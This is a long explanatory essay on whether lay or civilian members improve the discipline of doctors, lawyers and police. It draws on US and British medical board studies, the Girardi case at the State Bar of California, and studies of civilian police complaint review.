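Dolan and Urban (1983), in *The determinants of the effectiveness of medical disciplinary boards*, reached the opposite conclusion for 1960 to 1977. In most of those years, boards less dominated by doctors were more active, and the degree of dominance mattered more than any other factor they examined. But they also concluded that even boards with no physicians would have disciplined very few doctors. Boards did very little at the time, disciplining about six in every 10,000 doctors each year in the mid-1960s.

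The older study did not compare each board with itself over time, so differences between states could explain its result. Law and Hansen found some support for this in their own data. Boards with more lay members imposed more of the mildest sanctions, such as reprimands, but the relationship was no longer significant when the analysis adjusted for each board's usual level.

Both studies could still be right about their own periods. A few determined outsiders may have made a difference when boards did almost nothing. By the 1990s, malpractice suits, newspapers and insurers were pressuring every board, so lay members may have had less to add.

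A third study makes even the direction of the effect uncertain. Lillvis and McGrath (2016), in *Directing Discipline*, extended Law and Hansen's data to 2006 and used every year from 1993. In their main analysis, replacing one in ten of a board's doctors with a lay member was associated with 1.5 fewer actions per 1,000 doctors, a fall of about a fifth. In another analysis with more observations, the fall was only 0.6 and not statistically significant. Boards that oversee very few doctors add to the uncertainty, because a single extra case raises the rate of a board overseeing 500 doctors by two per 1,000.

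The share of lay members on medical boards cannot explain most of the differences between states today in how often boards discipline doctors. Ohio's board took serious disciplinary action almost eleven times as often as the board in neighbouring Indiana from 2021 to 2023, according to Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*.

Outsiders can influence a board without sitting on it. Lillvis and McGrath found that boards disciplined more doctors as state legislatures became more liberal, provided that one party controlled both the legislature and the governorship. They also describe a case in California, where the *Los Angeles Times* investigated deaths from prescription drugs and found that 0.1 per cent of doctors in the south of the state had written prescriptions that led to 17 per cent of those deaths. Legislators, who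 had power over the medical board that its lay members lacked, threatened to dissolve it, and the board promised to fill vacant posts and train investigators to use the state's prescription database. The reporters found the pattern by linking deaths to prescriptions, so they did not have to judge any doctor's treatment of a particular patient.

### Why a lay minority may change little

None of the boards in Law and Hansen's study had a lay majority. In 2003, only four of the 65 had more than 40 per cent lay members, and two had none. The study therefore cannot show what would happen if lay members could outvote the doctors.

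Law and Hansen reply that even a minority may have real influence, because boards usually seem to need near-unanimity to reach a decision. But a near-unanimity rule lets a minority block a sanction but not impose one. Suppose each doctor on a board of five has a 40 per cent chance of voting to sanction a certain colleague, and each lay member has a 70 per cent chance. If they vote independently and a simple majority is enough, five doctors impose the sanction 32 per cent of the time. Replacing two of them with lay members raises this to 54 per cent. If the vote must be unanimous, the same change raises it only from 1 to 3 per cent.

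Members talk before they vote, and lay members may simply follow the doctors. Allensworth and Gallagher suggest that public members may learn to expect a limited role in a system built on self-regulation. This explanation of the null result is plausible, but the voting data don't show it. Lay members have much less reason to defer to a doctor on whether someone who sold prescriptions should keep a licence than on whether a dose was dangerous.

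Wojcieszak studied the members of every state medical board and found that more than half of the public members had no measurable medical background, including in patient safety. On nearly half of the boards, public members made up at least a quarter of the voting members. Public members with medical experience would find it easier to follow a file and question a colleague's explanation. But a former hospital manager, for example, may also share some of the loyalties that lay members are supposed to counteract.

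California came close to giving its medical board a majority of lay members, which no other state's medical board had. In 2021, most of the board's members, including many of the doctors, supported the idea, according to an article on the website of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. The board then sponsored a bill, the California Legislature's *AB2060* (2022), to raise the number of public members from seven to eight out of 15. The amended text of *AB2060* would also have ended a ban on disciplinary panels with more public members than doctors. The legislator who introduced the bill shelved it in May 2022.

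### The British tribunals after Shipman

For about 150 years, doctors ran the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors. Statistics might have exposed the doctor Harold Shipman earlier. The public inquiry into his murders also examined how the GMC handled complaints, and concluded that it had put fairness to doctors ahead of protecting patients wherever its procedures left room for discretion. The inquiry recommended clear standards for every stage of a case and a separate body to decide the outcome.

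Lay people now fill half the seats on the governing council of the General Medical Council (GMC). After an investigation, two case examiners, at most one of them a doctor, must agree on what to do. They can close the case, issue a warning, agree with the doctor on changes to their practice, or send the case to the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service (MPTS), which began work in 2012.

A tribunal usually consists of a lawyer, who chairs it, a lay member and a doctor. They come from a pool of about 300 people. The service selects these people on merit, pays them, and trains them for several days and then again every year. But doctors are sometimes in the majority. Allensworth and Gallagher describe a case in which three of the six panels had two doctors and one non-doctor.

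The tribunal first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether the alleged events took place. If they did, it considers whether the doctor is now fit to practise, and only then chooses a sanction. Published guidance lists circumstances that make an offence more or less serious and suggests sanctions for some offences. The normal sanction for possessing child pornography, for example, is erasure from the medical register. A court may overturn a decision that misapplies the guidance.

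Courts can also increase a sanction. The GMC can appeal against a lenient decision, and so can the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of several health professions. In the year to March 2024, the Authority received 2,385 decisions and 30 cases (about one in 80) went to appeal, according to its *Learning Points Bulletin* (2024). These figures are not specific to doctors.

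Even a trained tribunal with both lay and medical members can believe a false account. Katie McAllister, a doctor, gave a friend prescription drugs, and the friend died of a suspected overdose. A court acquitted her of homicide but convicted her of supplying drugs and of possessing vials of a surgical sedative, which police had found at her home. In 2017 a tribunal accepted that she had taken the sedative from work by accident, and it suspended her. The GMC later learned that the vials' batch numbers suggested she had taken them on several occasions. A second tribunal found that she had lied, and struck her off in 2020. The lie could be detected from the batch numbers without expert judgement of her medical work.

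### How much medicine do the cases involve?

Doctors often object that a tribunal with fewer professionals will lack expertise. Allensworth and Gallagher reply that most disciplinary cases involve either plain misconduct, such as selling prescriptions, or errors so gross that judging them takes little specialist knowledge. Each tribunal also includes a doctor, and both sides can call expert witnesses.

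British figures suggest that this is broadly true but leaves out a substantial minority of cases. Caballero and Brown (2019), in *Engagement, not personal characteristics, was associated with the seriousness of regulatory adjudication*, examined all 1,049 doctors who received a tribunal decision between June 2012 and May 2017. About 33 per cent faced allegations of misconduct and 20 per cent had cases about criminal convictions or probity. But 30 per cent faced allegations about performance, which covers clinical skill as well as communication and respect.

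Performance cases tended to end in milder outcomes. The tribunals may have considered clinical errors less blameworthy than dishonesty, or easier to correct through training. They may also have found it harder to tell whether the doctor had made an error. The outcomes alone do not show which of these explanations applies.

Employers had referred 39 per cent of the doctors and members of the public 13 per cent, so here too people who know the work often screen the cases first.

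### Are British tribunals stricter?

Allensworth and Gallagher compared 264 Tennessee cases from 2016 to 2020 with 218 British cases from 2019 and 2020. They called a sanction severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, even temporarily. Tennessee's board imposed severe sanctions in 56 per cent of its cases, and the British tribunals in 88 per cent.

| Cases | Tennessee: severe sanctions | Britain: severe sanctions |
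|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 88% |
| Sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
| Fraud | 63% | 89% |

The Tennessee figures include doctors who gave up their licences or retired as part of a settlement. Allensworth and Gallagher argue that counting these outcomes as severe sanctions makes Tennessee look stricter than it is. For doctors who misused drugs or alcohol themselves, Tennessee imposed severe sanctions more often than Britain, but there were only 15 such cases and the difference was not significant.

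A larger study, *Two nations separated by a common goal* (2025), found an even wider gap. It compared 25,726 disciplinary decisions from 2014 to 2023, 93 per cent of them from the United States. US boards imposed severe sanctions in 28 per cent of cases, and British tribunals did so in 83 per cent. With a sample this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still arise if the two countries send different kinds of cases to a decision.

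### Which cases reach a decision

British tribunals hear only cases that the General Medical Council (GMC) considers serious. Caballero and Brown report that the GMC received complaints or other referrals about 27,411 doctors between June 2012 and December 2016. Only 1,049 of them, about one in 26, had received a tribunal decision by May 2017. The GMC can deal with less serious cases by warning the doctor or agreeing on restrictions, so those cases do not appear in the tribunal's figures.

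This could produce a large gap even if both countries treated every doctor identically. Suppose each has 100 proven cases, 40 grave and 60 minor, and suspends or strikes off only the doctors in the grave cases. If one country sends all 100 cases to a panel, its rate of severe sanctions is 40 per cent. If the other settles 50 of the minor cases with warnings and sends the remaining 50 cases to a panel, its rate is 80 per cent.

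US boards filter cases too. Allensworth and Gallagher estimate that US boards privately handle as many as nine in ten of the complaints they take seriously, while Britain handles fewer than a third that way. If so, filtering might even make US boards look stricter than they are. But the two systems may differ in which complaints they take seriously. The separate figures for sexual misconduct and fraud allow a comparison of more similar offences, but each category still ranges from minor to very grave.

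The percentages also depend on which doctors a study counts. In Caballero and Brown's study, the tribunal made no finding of impaired fitness to practise against 23 per cent of doctors. Suspensions and erasures made up 66 per cent of all outcomes, but 86 per cent of outcomes for doctors whose fitness to practise was found impaired. The 86 per cent figure is close to the British rates in the transatlantic comparisons, which cover decisions against doctors.

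A third of the British doctors did not attend their hearings. Their odds of a more serious outcome were about five times those of doctors who attended, after allowing for the type of allegation and several other factors. Staying away may have annoyed the tribunal or deprived it of evidence in the doctor's favour. Some doctors may also have stayed away because they expected to lose. Either way, the severity of a sanction partly reflects what the accused doctor does, as well as who sits on the panel.

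### Severe sanctions and detection

The United States takes serious action against a larger share of its doctors than Britain does. Allensworth and Gallagher give rates for 2018 of about 0.2 per 1,000 doctors in Tennessee and 0.08 per 1,000 in Britain. Both figures look low beside other counts, which also show a higher rate in the United States. Oshel and Steinbrook found 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 US doctors from 2021 to 2023. The suspensions and erasures that Caballero and Brown counted come to roughly 0.45 a year per 1,000 British doctors.

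Allensworth and Gallagher suggest that American doctors may commit more misconduct than British doctors. A doctor in a national health service has less to gain from unnecessary operations or selling prescriptions, and improper prescribing was common in the Tennessee cases but almost absent from the British ones. This explanation is reasonable, but sanction rates alone cannot confirm it, since they also depend on reporting and false alarms.

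A tribunal decides on a sanction only after finding that a doctor did wrong, so the severity of its sanctions doesn't measure how many guilty doctors it detects. Suppose one tribunal identifies ten of 100 guilty doctors and strikes off nine, while another identifies 60 and strikes off 30. The first strikes off 90 per cent of those it identifies and the second only 50 per cent, but the second removes more than three times as many guilty doctors. Neither comparison used cases in which the researchers knew independently who was guilty.

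The comparisons also cannot isolate the effect of lay members, because the British reforms also introduced a separate tribunal, lawyers, pay, training, detailed guidance and appeals against lenient decisions. British tribunals also hold public hearings in cases that a US board would often settle. Any of these differences could make sanctions more severe. Guidance that recommends erasure for a particular offence, for example, might do so even if every tribunal member were a doctor. The evidence supports the British system as a whole more strongly than any particular number of lay members.

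### Leniency in sexual misconduct cases

British critics consider their own tribunals too lenient. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's statement *Urgent reform urged after nearly 1 in 4 sexual misconduct rulings fail* (2025) summarises a review by the surgeon Mei Nortley and her colleagues of 222 tribunal cases from August 2023 to August 2024, 55 of which involved sexual misconduct. The tribunals found the doctor unfit to practise in 46 of the 55 cases. In 35 of those 46, they imposed the sanction the General Medical Council (GMC) had proposed. In the other 11, they suspended a doctor whom the GMC wanted to strike off.

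The GMC's proposed sanction is an imperfect standard because the GMC acts as the prosecutor, and a tribunal that always agreed with it would add no independent judgement. But every disagreement favoured the doctor, which is hard to dismiss as random variation around the right sanction.

These tribunals struck off 65 per cent of the 46 doctors and suspended the other 35 per cent. Both sanctions count as "severe" in the transatlantic comparison, so the tribunals would have looked perfectly strict by that measure, which does not distinguish a doctor who returns to work after a few months from one who never practises again.

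One of the suspended doctors began exchanging messages with a vulnerable patient when the patient was 13, and later entered a sexual relationship with them. The panel suspended him for 12 months, citing his insight, remorse and efforts to change, according to the BBC's *Doctor sexual misconduct hearings too lenient, review suggests*. The Tennessee panel had relied on a similar impression when it restored Lapaglia's licence. Lay members can assess remorse without knowing any medicine, but a guilty doctor has an incentive to display it. Accused doctors often have lawyers who advise them on presenting such mitigating factors, while their victims are not eligible for legal representation, according to an article from the BMJ Group. The article proposes specialist panels for these cases and less reliance on mitigation.

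Appeals have not always produced the result regulators wanted. In August 2024, after a 19-day hearing, a tribunal suspended a transplant surgeon who had sexually harassed colleagues for eight months and saw no need to review his case before he returned (Calver, 2025, *General Medical Council & Anor v Gilbert*, High Court). The GMC, which wanted to strike him off, and the Professional Standards Authority both appealed, but the Court of Appeal upheld the decision not to ban him (Dean, 2026, *Sexual misconduct in medicine*). The GMC says a significant proportion of its appeals do lead to stronger sanctions.

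The tribunal service has since tightened its guidance, which from November 2025 sets out ranges of expected sanctions for doctors who pose a low, medium or high risk to the public (Tanner, 2025, *New tribunal guidance after doctor avoids ban over 'one-off rape'*). RCS England (2025) wants tribunal members to be thoroughly trained in the changes, because they will still have to judge how much risk each doctor poses.

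## Lay people in the discipline of lawyers

Doctors who judge other doctors know medicine but not necessarily regulation, which is one argument for giving outsiders a larger say. The argument is weaker for lawyers. *Reimagining Attorney Discipline* (2026), published in Harvard Law School's magazine The Practice, points out that lawyers who judge lawyers may already be experts in regulation. They weigh evidence and apply rules for a living, so a lay member of their tribunal has less to offer besides independence.

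Independence is valuable here because lawyers run much of the disciplinary system. Chan and Whalen-Bridge, in *Who is Worthy?*, describe the traditional US arrangement, in which a state's supreme court oversees discipline, a board administers it, and a committee of legally trained people hears the cases. The supreme court's judges are lawyers too, and Ronald Minkoff, a New York lawyer interviewed in The Practice, says that lawyers often contribute to judges' election campaigns.

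According to Chan and Whalen-Bridge, countries add lay members because they suspect lawyers of protecting one another, want someone to speak for clients, or think that discipline lacks moral authority without the public. A lay member can address the last concern just by being present.

### Lay seats in four systems

Minnesota appointed three lay members to its lawyers' board in 1972, when only a handful of US states had any. *Nonlawyer Involvement in the Disciplinary System*, from the Office of Lawyers Professional Responsibility, reports that the board now has nine non-lawyers, 13 lawyers and a chair, and that non-lawyers must make up at least 20 per cent of each of the state's 21 district committees. In July 2024, nine committees fell short, including three small ones with no non-lawyers.

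In England and Wales, the disciplinary tribunal for solicitors had 32 solicitor members and 14 lay members in 2018. Barristers, who mostly argue cases in court, face disciplinary panels of three or five people, at least one of them lay. The Legal Ombudsman, who must be a lay person, handles complaints about poor service but passes allegations of misconduct to the lawyers' regulators.

In 2004, Japan gave non-lawyers a vote on the local bar association committees that first review complaints against lawyers, but this gave them little more power. These committees decide whether a second committee should consider discipline, and their non-lawyer members could previously only express opinions. According to one report, only nine of the 109 members in the Tokyo Bar Association were non-lawyers. Most of them aren't lay people in the ordinary sense either, since they are judges, prosecutors and "persons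 of learning and experience", whom many believe to be mainly law professors.

The 2004 reform also created a review board of 11 people from outside the legal professions. If the bar refuses to pursue a complaint and rejects an objection, the complainant can ask this board to review the case. Two-thirds of the members present must agree before the board can send the case back, and the local committee can still decide not to discipline the lawyer. The complainant cannot then take the case to court, although a lawyer who receives a sanction can.

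Singapore puts lay people on the committees that investigate complaints against lawyers, but three Supreme Court judges decide the most serious cases. The country had abolished juries in 1969, partly out of distrust of lay people's competence. Chan and Whalen-Bridge describe the lay people it later included in disciplining lawyers as educated professionals.

### Testimony that lay members help

There is little evidence that any of these lay members change decisions. In Japan and Singapore, most of the stages at which they serve are confidential, and Chan and Whalen-Bridge found no performance data to analyse. The evidence from Minnesota is testimony from the lawyers' board, which in a 1978 report credited lay members with insights that lawyers might have overlooked.

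Bruce Green, a law professor who used to sit on disciplinary panels in the United States, describes in The Practice a case where all the lawyers on a panel thought the accused lawyer had done nothing wrong, and the only non-lawyer disagreed. The chair helped the non-lawyer write a dissent, and an appeal court agreed with the dissent. Green also doubts that lawyers are any better than other people at deciding which witness to believe.

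His story shows that a lay member can be right when the lawyers are wrong, at least by an appeal court's standard. But people remember such cases because they are striking, and nobody has counted the lay dissents that courts rejected. To measure how often lay dissenters are right, researchers would need a full set of split votes and an independent way to tell who was right. Even simple counts relating the share of lay members to the number of sanctions, which exist for medical boards, seem to be missing for lawyers.

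*The Role of Non-lawyers on Administrative Tribunals* (Knudsen Latta, 2014) reports an anonymous survey of the views of lay members of Alaska's mixed administrative tribunals, which decide many kinds of legal claims with the help of a professional judge. These tribunals don't specifically deal with lawyers' conduct, but their lay members, like those in lawyer discipline, work beside someone who knows the law much better. The worry is that they defer to the judge, as lay members of medical boards may defer to doctors.

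Knudsen Latta asked whether lay members saw themselves as the judge's equals or subordinates, how they understood the duty to be impartial, and what would help them take part. They wanted training in making decisions and more respect for their role. According to the journal's *Note from the Editor* (2014), she argues that lay members take the work quite seriously.

That partly answers lawyers who think lay members are careless, but it doesn't show that lay members decide well. People who defer to a judge may not notice it or may not like to admit it. Knudsen Latta herself writes that appointing people to represent the public or consumers generally does not affect how tribunals make decisions.

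### Checks on clients' money

Some misconduct by lawyers can be found without judging their legal work. Lawyers often hold money for their clients, such as a settlement from an insurer, and must keep it in a trust account separate from their own money. One account may hold many clients' money, and its balance should always equal the total the lawyer owes them. Anyone who can add can understand a shortfall.

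In California, banks tell the State Bar, the agency that licenses lawyers, when a trust account has too little money to cover a payment. The cause may be theft or bad bookkeeping, but when it is theft, the report can come long after the money was taken. If a lawyer holds $50,000 for each of four clients and secretly takes $50,000, the first three clients can still collect in full, and only the fourth client's cheque bounces. If a new client's settlement arrives before then, that cheque clears too, so at a busy firm the theft can go unnoticed for years.

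An audit could find the same theft on the first day, because the account would hold $150,000 when the lawyer owed $200,000. California began mandatory reviews in September 2025 with 100 randomly chosen lawyers, after a trial with 21 firms. The State Bar of California (2026) has since expanded the reviews to 400 lawyers. The accountants who carry them out have often found that lawyers at firms of every size fail to keep the required records.

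Random selection reaches lawyers whose clients suspect nothing. The trial could not do that, because its firms had volunteered, and a lawyer who is stealing is unlikely to volunteer. But California has more than 200,000 active lawyers. If all were equally likely to be chosen, 400 reviews a year would give each lawyer only about an 8 per cent chance of a review in a 40-year career. The chance is higher if the bar chooses only among lawyers with trust accounts.

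Both checks can miss money that never enters the account. Kelly Duford Williams, a San Diego lawyer, won a client $109,000 from an insurer over exposure to mould. The client should have received $65,400, but Williams spent the money without depositing it in the trust account, according to the Times of San Diego (2026). That theft left no shortfall for the bank to report. To detect it, an accountant would have needed to compare the account with the insurer's payments or the client's case file. Williams's clients complained, and a fund that California lawyers pay for eventually gave 13 of them more than $365,000.

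Bank notices of insufficient funds fell from 1,402 in the 2023 financial year to 738 in 2025. The State Bar thinks training and new reporting rules probably explain the drop. More than half of it came before the first mandatory reviews, so the reviews can't have caused most of it. The drop also doesn't show that theft has fallen by half, because better bookkeeping prevents accidental overdrafts and a lawyer who steals carefully avoids overdrawing the account.

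### Thomas Girardi and the State Bar of California

California introduced the accountants' reviews after failing to stop Thomas Girardi, a lawyer who represented injured people and bereaved families. The ABA Journal reports that federal prosecutors accused him of stealing more than $18 million from clients. He has since been convicted.

The State Bar of California's *Open Letter Regarding the State Bar's Thomas V. Girardi Disclosure* (2022) lists 205 disciplinary matters involving Girardi over 40 years. About 120 involved trust accounts. The bar had opened 136 of the 205 before December 2020, when a petition was filed to force his firm into bankruptcy, but it had never publicly disciplined him by then. The California Supreme Court disbarred him in June 2022, after a lawsuit accused him of keeping money meant for the families of people who died in a plane crash.

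According to the list, the bar closed many complaints for insufficient evidence, meaning that it did not expect to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. One of these, from 1989, listed 11 lawsuits. In 1993 the bar dropped two complaints alleging that Girardi had failed to deposit or account for money, because he and the complainants had settled the matter between them. Closing a case about missing money for this reason is dangerous, because a lawyer who steals from many clients can use one client's money to pay off another who complains.

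A state senator said he was surprised that the State Bar of California had no system for linking complaints about the same lawyer. The bar replied in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) that staff had looked for patterns by hand but had no clear rules for using what they found. On one day in August 1992, the bar closed six matters about Girardi with private measures, and two of them included allegations that he had misappropriated money. Somebody probably considered those six together, so seeing a pattern was not enough to bring about public discipline.

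A panel that reviewed complainants' objections ordered the bar to reopen one matter in 1990 and another in 1991. The first was among the six that ended privately, and the bar closed the second again for lack of evidence. The panel could only return a case to the people who may have wanted to drop it, and Japan's review board has the same weakness.

Two later investigations looked for the reasons. In 2021 the lawyer Alyse Lazar read 115 of the closed files, at a cost of about $25,000. She found that the bar had closed some complaints without fully investigating them and others even though the facts called for discipline. It was especially poor at examining large, busy trust accounts. She found no sign in the files that Girardi had influenced anyone.

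Aaron May, a former federal prosecutor, then led a $1.2 million investigation with the power to demand evidence. His team interviewed 74 witnesses and reviewed over 950,000 documents. They found that a bar employee and his wife had received gifts and payments worth an estimated $1 million or more from Girardi through his firm. People with conflicts of interest had closed eight Girardi cases. A senior official had also secretly written decisions for outside lawyers the bar had brought in to act independently, including a recommendation to close a complaint about Girardi.

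Lazar could detect poor work because the files recorded what investigators had and hadn't done, but she could not detect the gifts, which nobody had recorded in them. A lay member reading the same files could not have detected the gifts either, however independent. But only eight of the 136 matters had tainted closures, so corruption probably explains less of the failure than weak investigation does, unless Girardi's influence went further than May could prove.

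The State Bar of California now automatically searches complaints for patterns, using 25 categories of allegation. It no longer closes a case just because the complainant withdraws, and it must investigate even a small overdraft if the lawyer has had a similar problem in the past two years. Lawyers must report their trust accounts every year. The bar also checks staff for conflicts of interest, and public members make up a larger share of its governing board than before, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023).

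Of these changes, the rules about patterns and withdrawn complaints deal most directly with what went wrong. People don't need legal training to be alarmed when dozens of clients report problems with their money. But the complaints were confidential, so outsiders could not see how many there were.

### Judging the quality of legal advice

Missing money is easier to detect than bad advice. If an adviser overlooks a benefit that a client could have claimed, the client may never find out. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) used several measures to test whether lawyers give better advice than non-lawyers. Its results also give some idea of what clients notice.

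The researchers studied 143 organisations in England and Wales that gave publicly funded advice between 1997 and 1999. In 43 of these, most of the advisers were not lawyers. Nearly all of the other 100 organisations were solicitors' firms. The researchers concentrated on welfare benefits, debt, housing and employment, and did not assess work in court.

The researchers used records of 82,705 closed cases to study case outcomes. Their client survey drew 867 usable replies, a response rate of 28 per cent. For peer review, they chose seven experienced solicitors from 170 applicants and trained them to mark files on a five-point scale, from non-performance to excellence. They had two reviewers mark each of about a quarter of the files to check whether the reviewers agreed.

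| Measure | Non-lawyers | Solicitors |
|---|---|---|
| Clients rating the service excellent or very good | 76% | 70% |
| Clients rating it poor or very poor | 8% | 13% |
| Files marked above basic competence | 41% | 24% |
| Files marked below basic competence | 25% | 25% |

Non-lawyers did better than solicitors on client ratings, case outcomes and peer review. After adjustment for the type of case and the time spent, solicitors were about a quarter as likely as non-lawyers to win money for the client in welfare benefits cases, and about half as likely in employment cases. Housing results were mixed. After similar adjustments, the difference in client ratings fell just short of statistical significance, but the difference in peer reviewers' marks remained significant.

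The peer marks are the most persuasive because the reviewers were solicitors. If they had favoured their own profession, solicitors would have come out ahead. However, the reviewers knew whose files they were reading, and the researchers had picked reviewers who had worked in both sectors.

In another test, four people with invented problems visited advisers without revealing who they were, and the reviewers judged the advice they received. This time the reviewers had more concerns about the non-lawyers, although the difference was not statistically significant. Non-lawyer agencies often used volunteers for first interviews, whereas the files mostly recorded the work of paid specialists. An overseer who read only the files would therefore have missed the weakest part of the service. The visitors also had trouble getting an appointment in five of 12 attempts at non-lawyer agencies, compared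 with five of 33 at solicitors' firms.

Clients and reviewers favoured the same group, but they might not have picked out the same bad cases. Reviewers rated a quarter of the files in each group below basic competence, while only 8 to 13 per cent of clients called the service poor. The comparison is rough because the clients and the files came from different samples and most clients did not reply. But it fits Moorhead and colleagues' view that clients can say whether an adviser listened and kept them informed, but can reveal very little about whether the advice was correct.

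The effect of payment on the solicitors' work supports this. The researchers randomly assigned the solicitors' firms to three kinds of contract, and those that received a fixed sum for a minimum number of cases did the worst work. Moorhead and colleagues suspect that if advisers competed on price, they would cut the quality that clients can't see.

The non-lawyers got better results, but their cases usually took at least two and a half hours longer and cost about twice as much, partly because their contracts rewarded them for the hours they worked. They still did better after the researchers adjusted for time. Some of their advantage may come from greater commitment, since they worked for non-profit organisations.

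Moorhead and colleagues think specialisation matters more than a legal qualification, and two earlier studies of people who represent others at hearings reached a similar conclusion. The non-lawyers in these studies were experienced advisers, so their success is weak evidence of how an ordinary member of the public would do on a disciplinary panel. It is more useful for deciding who should count as a peer. Many law students learn nothing about welfare benefits, and a commercial lawyer might be a worse judge of a benefits case than a specialist adviser with no law degree.

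## Civilian review of police complaints

Most civilians who review complaints against the police have never done police work, unlike the non-lawyers in the British advice study, who had years of practice. Officers object that such people can't judge a decision to use force, which an officer may have made in a second or two. But cities set up civilian oversight because many people did not believe the police could investigate themselves.

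### Who investigates, who reviews and who audits

By about 2021, more than 160 places in the United States had some form of civilian oversight, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Civilian Oversight*. It cites research on 97 oversight bodies, which fall into three groups.

About 35 per cent of civilian oversight bodies investigate complaints themselves. The largest of these is New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB). Its paid investigators interview the complainant, the witnesses and the officers, and collect police records and video. A panel of three board members then reads the file and decides each allegation by majority vote. Board members chosen by the police commissioner must have worked in law enforcement, and the others must not have. A panel normally includes one of the commissioner's choices. If the panel finds misconduct, it recommends a penalty, which the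 commissioner can reject.

Civilian investigators can look for evidence that a police investigator might prefer not to find, but they need the police to hand over much of it. New York's board can issue subpoenas, which very few oversight bodies can do, and city law requires the police to cooperate. Even so, *This Is What Transparency Looks Like* (Nahra, 2025) cites an internal memo that listed about a dozen kinds of record the police had withheld or partly blacked out.

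In about 40 per cent of the bodies, the police investigate and civilians review the finished investigation. The reviewers can criticise it or disagree with the outcome, but the police chief usually makes the final decision. The reviewers see only what the police put in the file. They may notice, for example, that nobody interviewed an obvious witness, but they can't know what that witness would have said.

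The remaining 25 per cent are auditors or monitors, who look for patterns across many investigations and examine the department's policies and training. An auditor could notice that investigators in one district almost never believe a complainant, which no single file would show. Because auditors concentrate on the system rather than on individual officers' conduct, they often reach no verdict that the chief could overrule, but the chief can ignore their advice.

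Few civilian bodies can punish an officer. Among those that oversee the 50 largest US police agencies, only six had some disciplinary power. In a survey of oversight agencies, 78 per cent said police executives listened carefully to their recommendations, but only 46 per cent said the executives frequently carried them out.

### Do civilians find more misconduct?

Sustaining a complaint, or "substantiating" it in New York, means finding that the officer did what the complainant alleged and broke the rules by doing so. Researchers often compare departments by the share of complaints they sustain. Using a 2002 national survey of police agencies, Hickman (2006) found that agencies with a civilian review board sustained 6 per cent of complaints about force, compared with 11 per cent at agencies without one.

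Terrill and Ingram (2015), in *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*, seem to contradict this. They examined 5,563 allegations by members of the public against officers in eight US cities, covering two years in each city between 2004 and 2008. They counted each allegation against each officer separately and included only investigated allegations.

| Who handled complaints | Cities | Allegations | Sustained | Adjusted odds ratio |
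|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal affairs only | Columbus, Fort Wayne | 1,967 | 11.8% | 1 (baseline) |
| Internal affairs or commanders | Colorado Springs | 813 | 10.0% | 0.85 (not significant) |
| The same, with civilian review | St. Petersburg, Knoxville, Charlotte | 769 | 18.6% | 1.78 |
| The same, with a civilian intake office | Portland | 1,285 | 2.2% | 0.20 |
| Internal affairs and civilian investigators | Albuquerque | 729 | 16.5% | 1.22 (not significant) |

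Internal affairs is the police unit that investigates other officers. The last column adjusts for the type of allegation, such as force or rudeness. The odds of an allegation being sustained were 78 per cent higher where civilians reviewed the outcome of a police investigation than where internal affairs worked alone. If internal affairs alone would have sustained 12 per cent of a set of allegations, those odds imply that just under 20 per cent would be sustained with civilian review.

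Terrill and Ingram suggest that police investigators may take more care when they know an outsider will check their conclusions. If so, reviewers could improve an investigation even without finding any mistakes.

But the result comes from comparing three cities with two others, which may have differed in many other ways. St. Petersburg alone produced half of the sustained allegations in the three cities with civilian review. It sustained 29 per cent of its allegations, while Knoxville and Charlotte together sustained 13.5 per cent. After adjustment for the type of allegation and who investigated it, Knoxville and Charlotte also sustained significantly more than Columbus did, so St. Petersburg doesn't account for the whole difference. Even so, five cities are too few to show that civilian review caused it.

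A second analysis compared types of investigator. An officer's own commanders had 39 per cent lower odds of sustaining an allegation than internal affairs did, perhaps because they were too close to the officer. They may also have understood the evidence better and rightly cleared more officers. Civilian investigators, whom only Albuquerque had, were no more likely to sustain an allegation than internal affairs, but that estimate is imprecise, and the civilians handled serious allegations while internal affairs handled minor ones.

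### Why the two studies can both be right

Hickman looked only at complaints about force, while most of the allegations Terrill and Ingram studied concerned other matters. Their eight cities sustained only 21 of 1,108 force allegations. The three cities with civilian review sustained six of 188, and the two with internal affairs alone sustained five of 358. These counts of sustained allegations are too small to support or contradict Hickman's findings.

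A civilian review board may also change who complains. Suppose a city receives 100 complaints about force and sustains 11. It then opens a board, and people who would not have gone to a police station start to complain, some with weaker evidence. If the city now receives 200 complaints and sustains 12, the share it sustains falls from 11 to 6 per cent, even though it sustains one more complaint than before.

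In one survey, nearly eight in ten oversight bodies began after a local crisis over force or racially biased policing. Such a crisis is probably more likely in a city where the police rarely sustain complaints, so the city's low rate may predate its board. The older comparison of medical boards had the same problem.

Hickman's comparison also grouped different kinds of board together. Portland's civilian office mainly took in complaints and decided which to pass on, and the police there sustained very few, whereas St. Petersburg's reviewers checked the outcome. A national average that includes both kinds is a poor guide to either.

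Even a reliable increase in sustained complaints might only mean that civilians were more sceptical of all officers. A truthful complaint can also fail because there was no other evidence or because the rules allowed what the officer did. In 2025, New York's board closed 14,524 allegations against officers of the lowest rank. It substantiated 15 per cent of them, according to figures in the *2025 Annual Report on CCRB* by the NYC PBA, the city's largest police union. The board ruled that the officer had acted within police guidelines in 25 per cent and that the allegation was unfounded in 13 per cent, and it could not reach a conclusion in 11 per cent. It closed the remaining 36 per cent in other ways, often without a full investigation.

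In Terrill and Ingram's study, the odds that investigators would sustain an allegation were 43 per cent lower if the complainant was Black rather than white, after adjustment for the city and the type of allegation. Investigators may have been biased, or the complaints may have differed in ways the study did not measure. Either way, the share of complaints sustained is poor evidence of what happened.

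### Arrests, deaths and racial disparities

Other researchers have studied police behavior rather than the number of complaints sustained. They can't assign civilian boards to cities at random, so they use quasi-experiments, which compare places or periods with and without a board and try to allow for other differences.

The Council on Criminal Justice describes a 2019 study that drew on a survey of 80 places with civilian boards. The boards were associated with smaller racial disparities in arrests for disorderly conduct and in killings by the police. The size of the reduction depended on the board's power to investigate. An effect on disorderly conduct arrests is plausible because officers can often choose whether to make them, and might be more careful if they expected someone to ask why.

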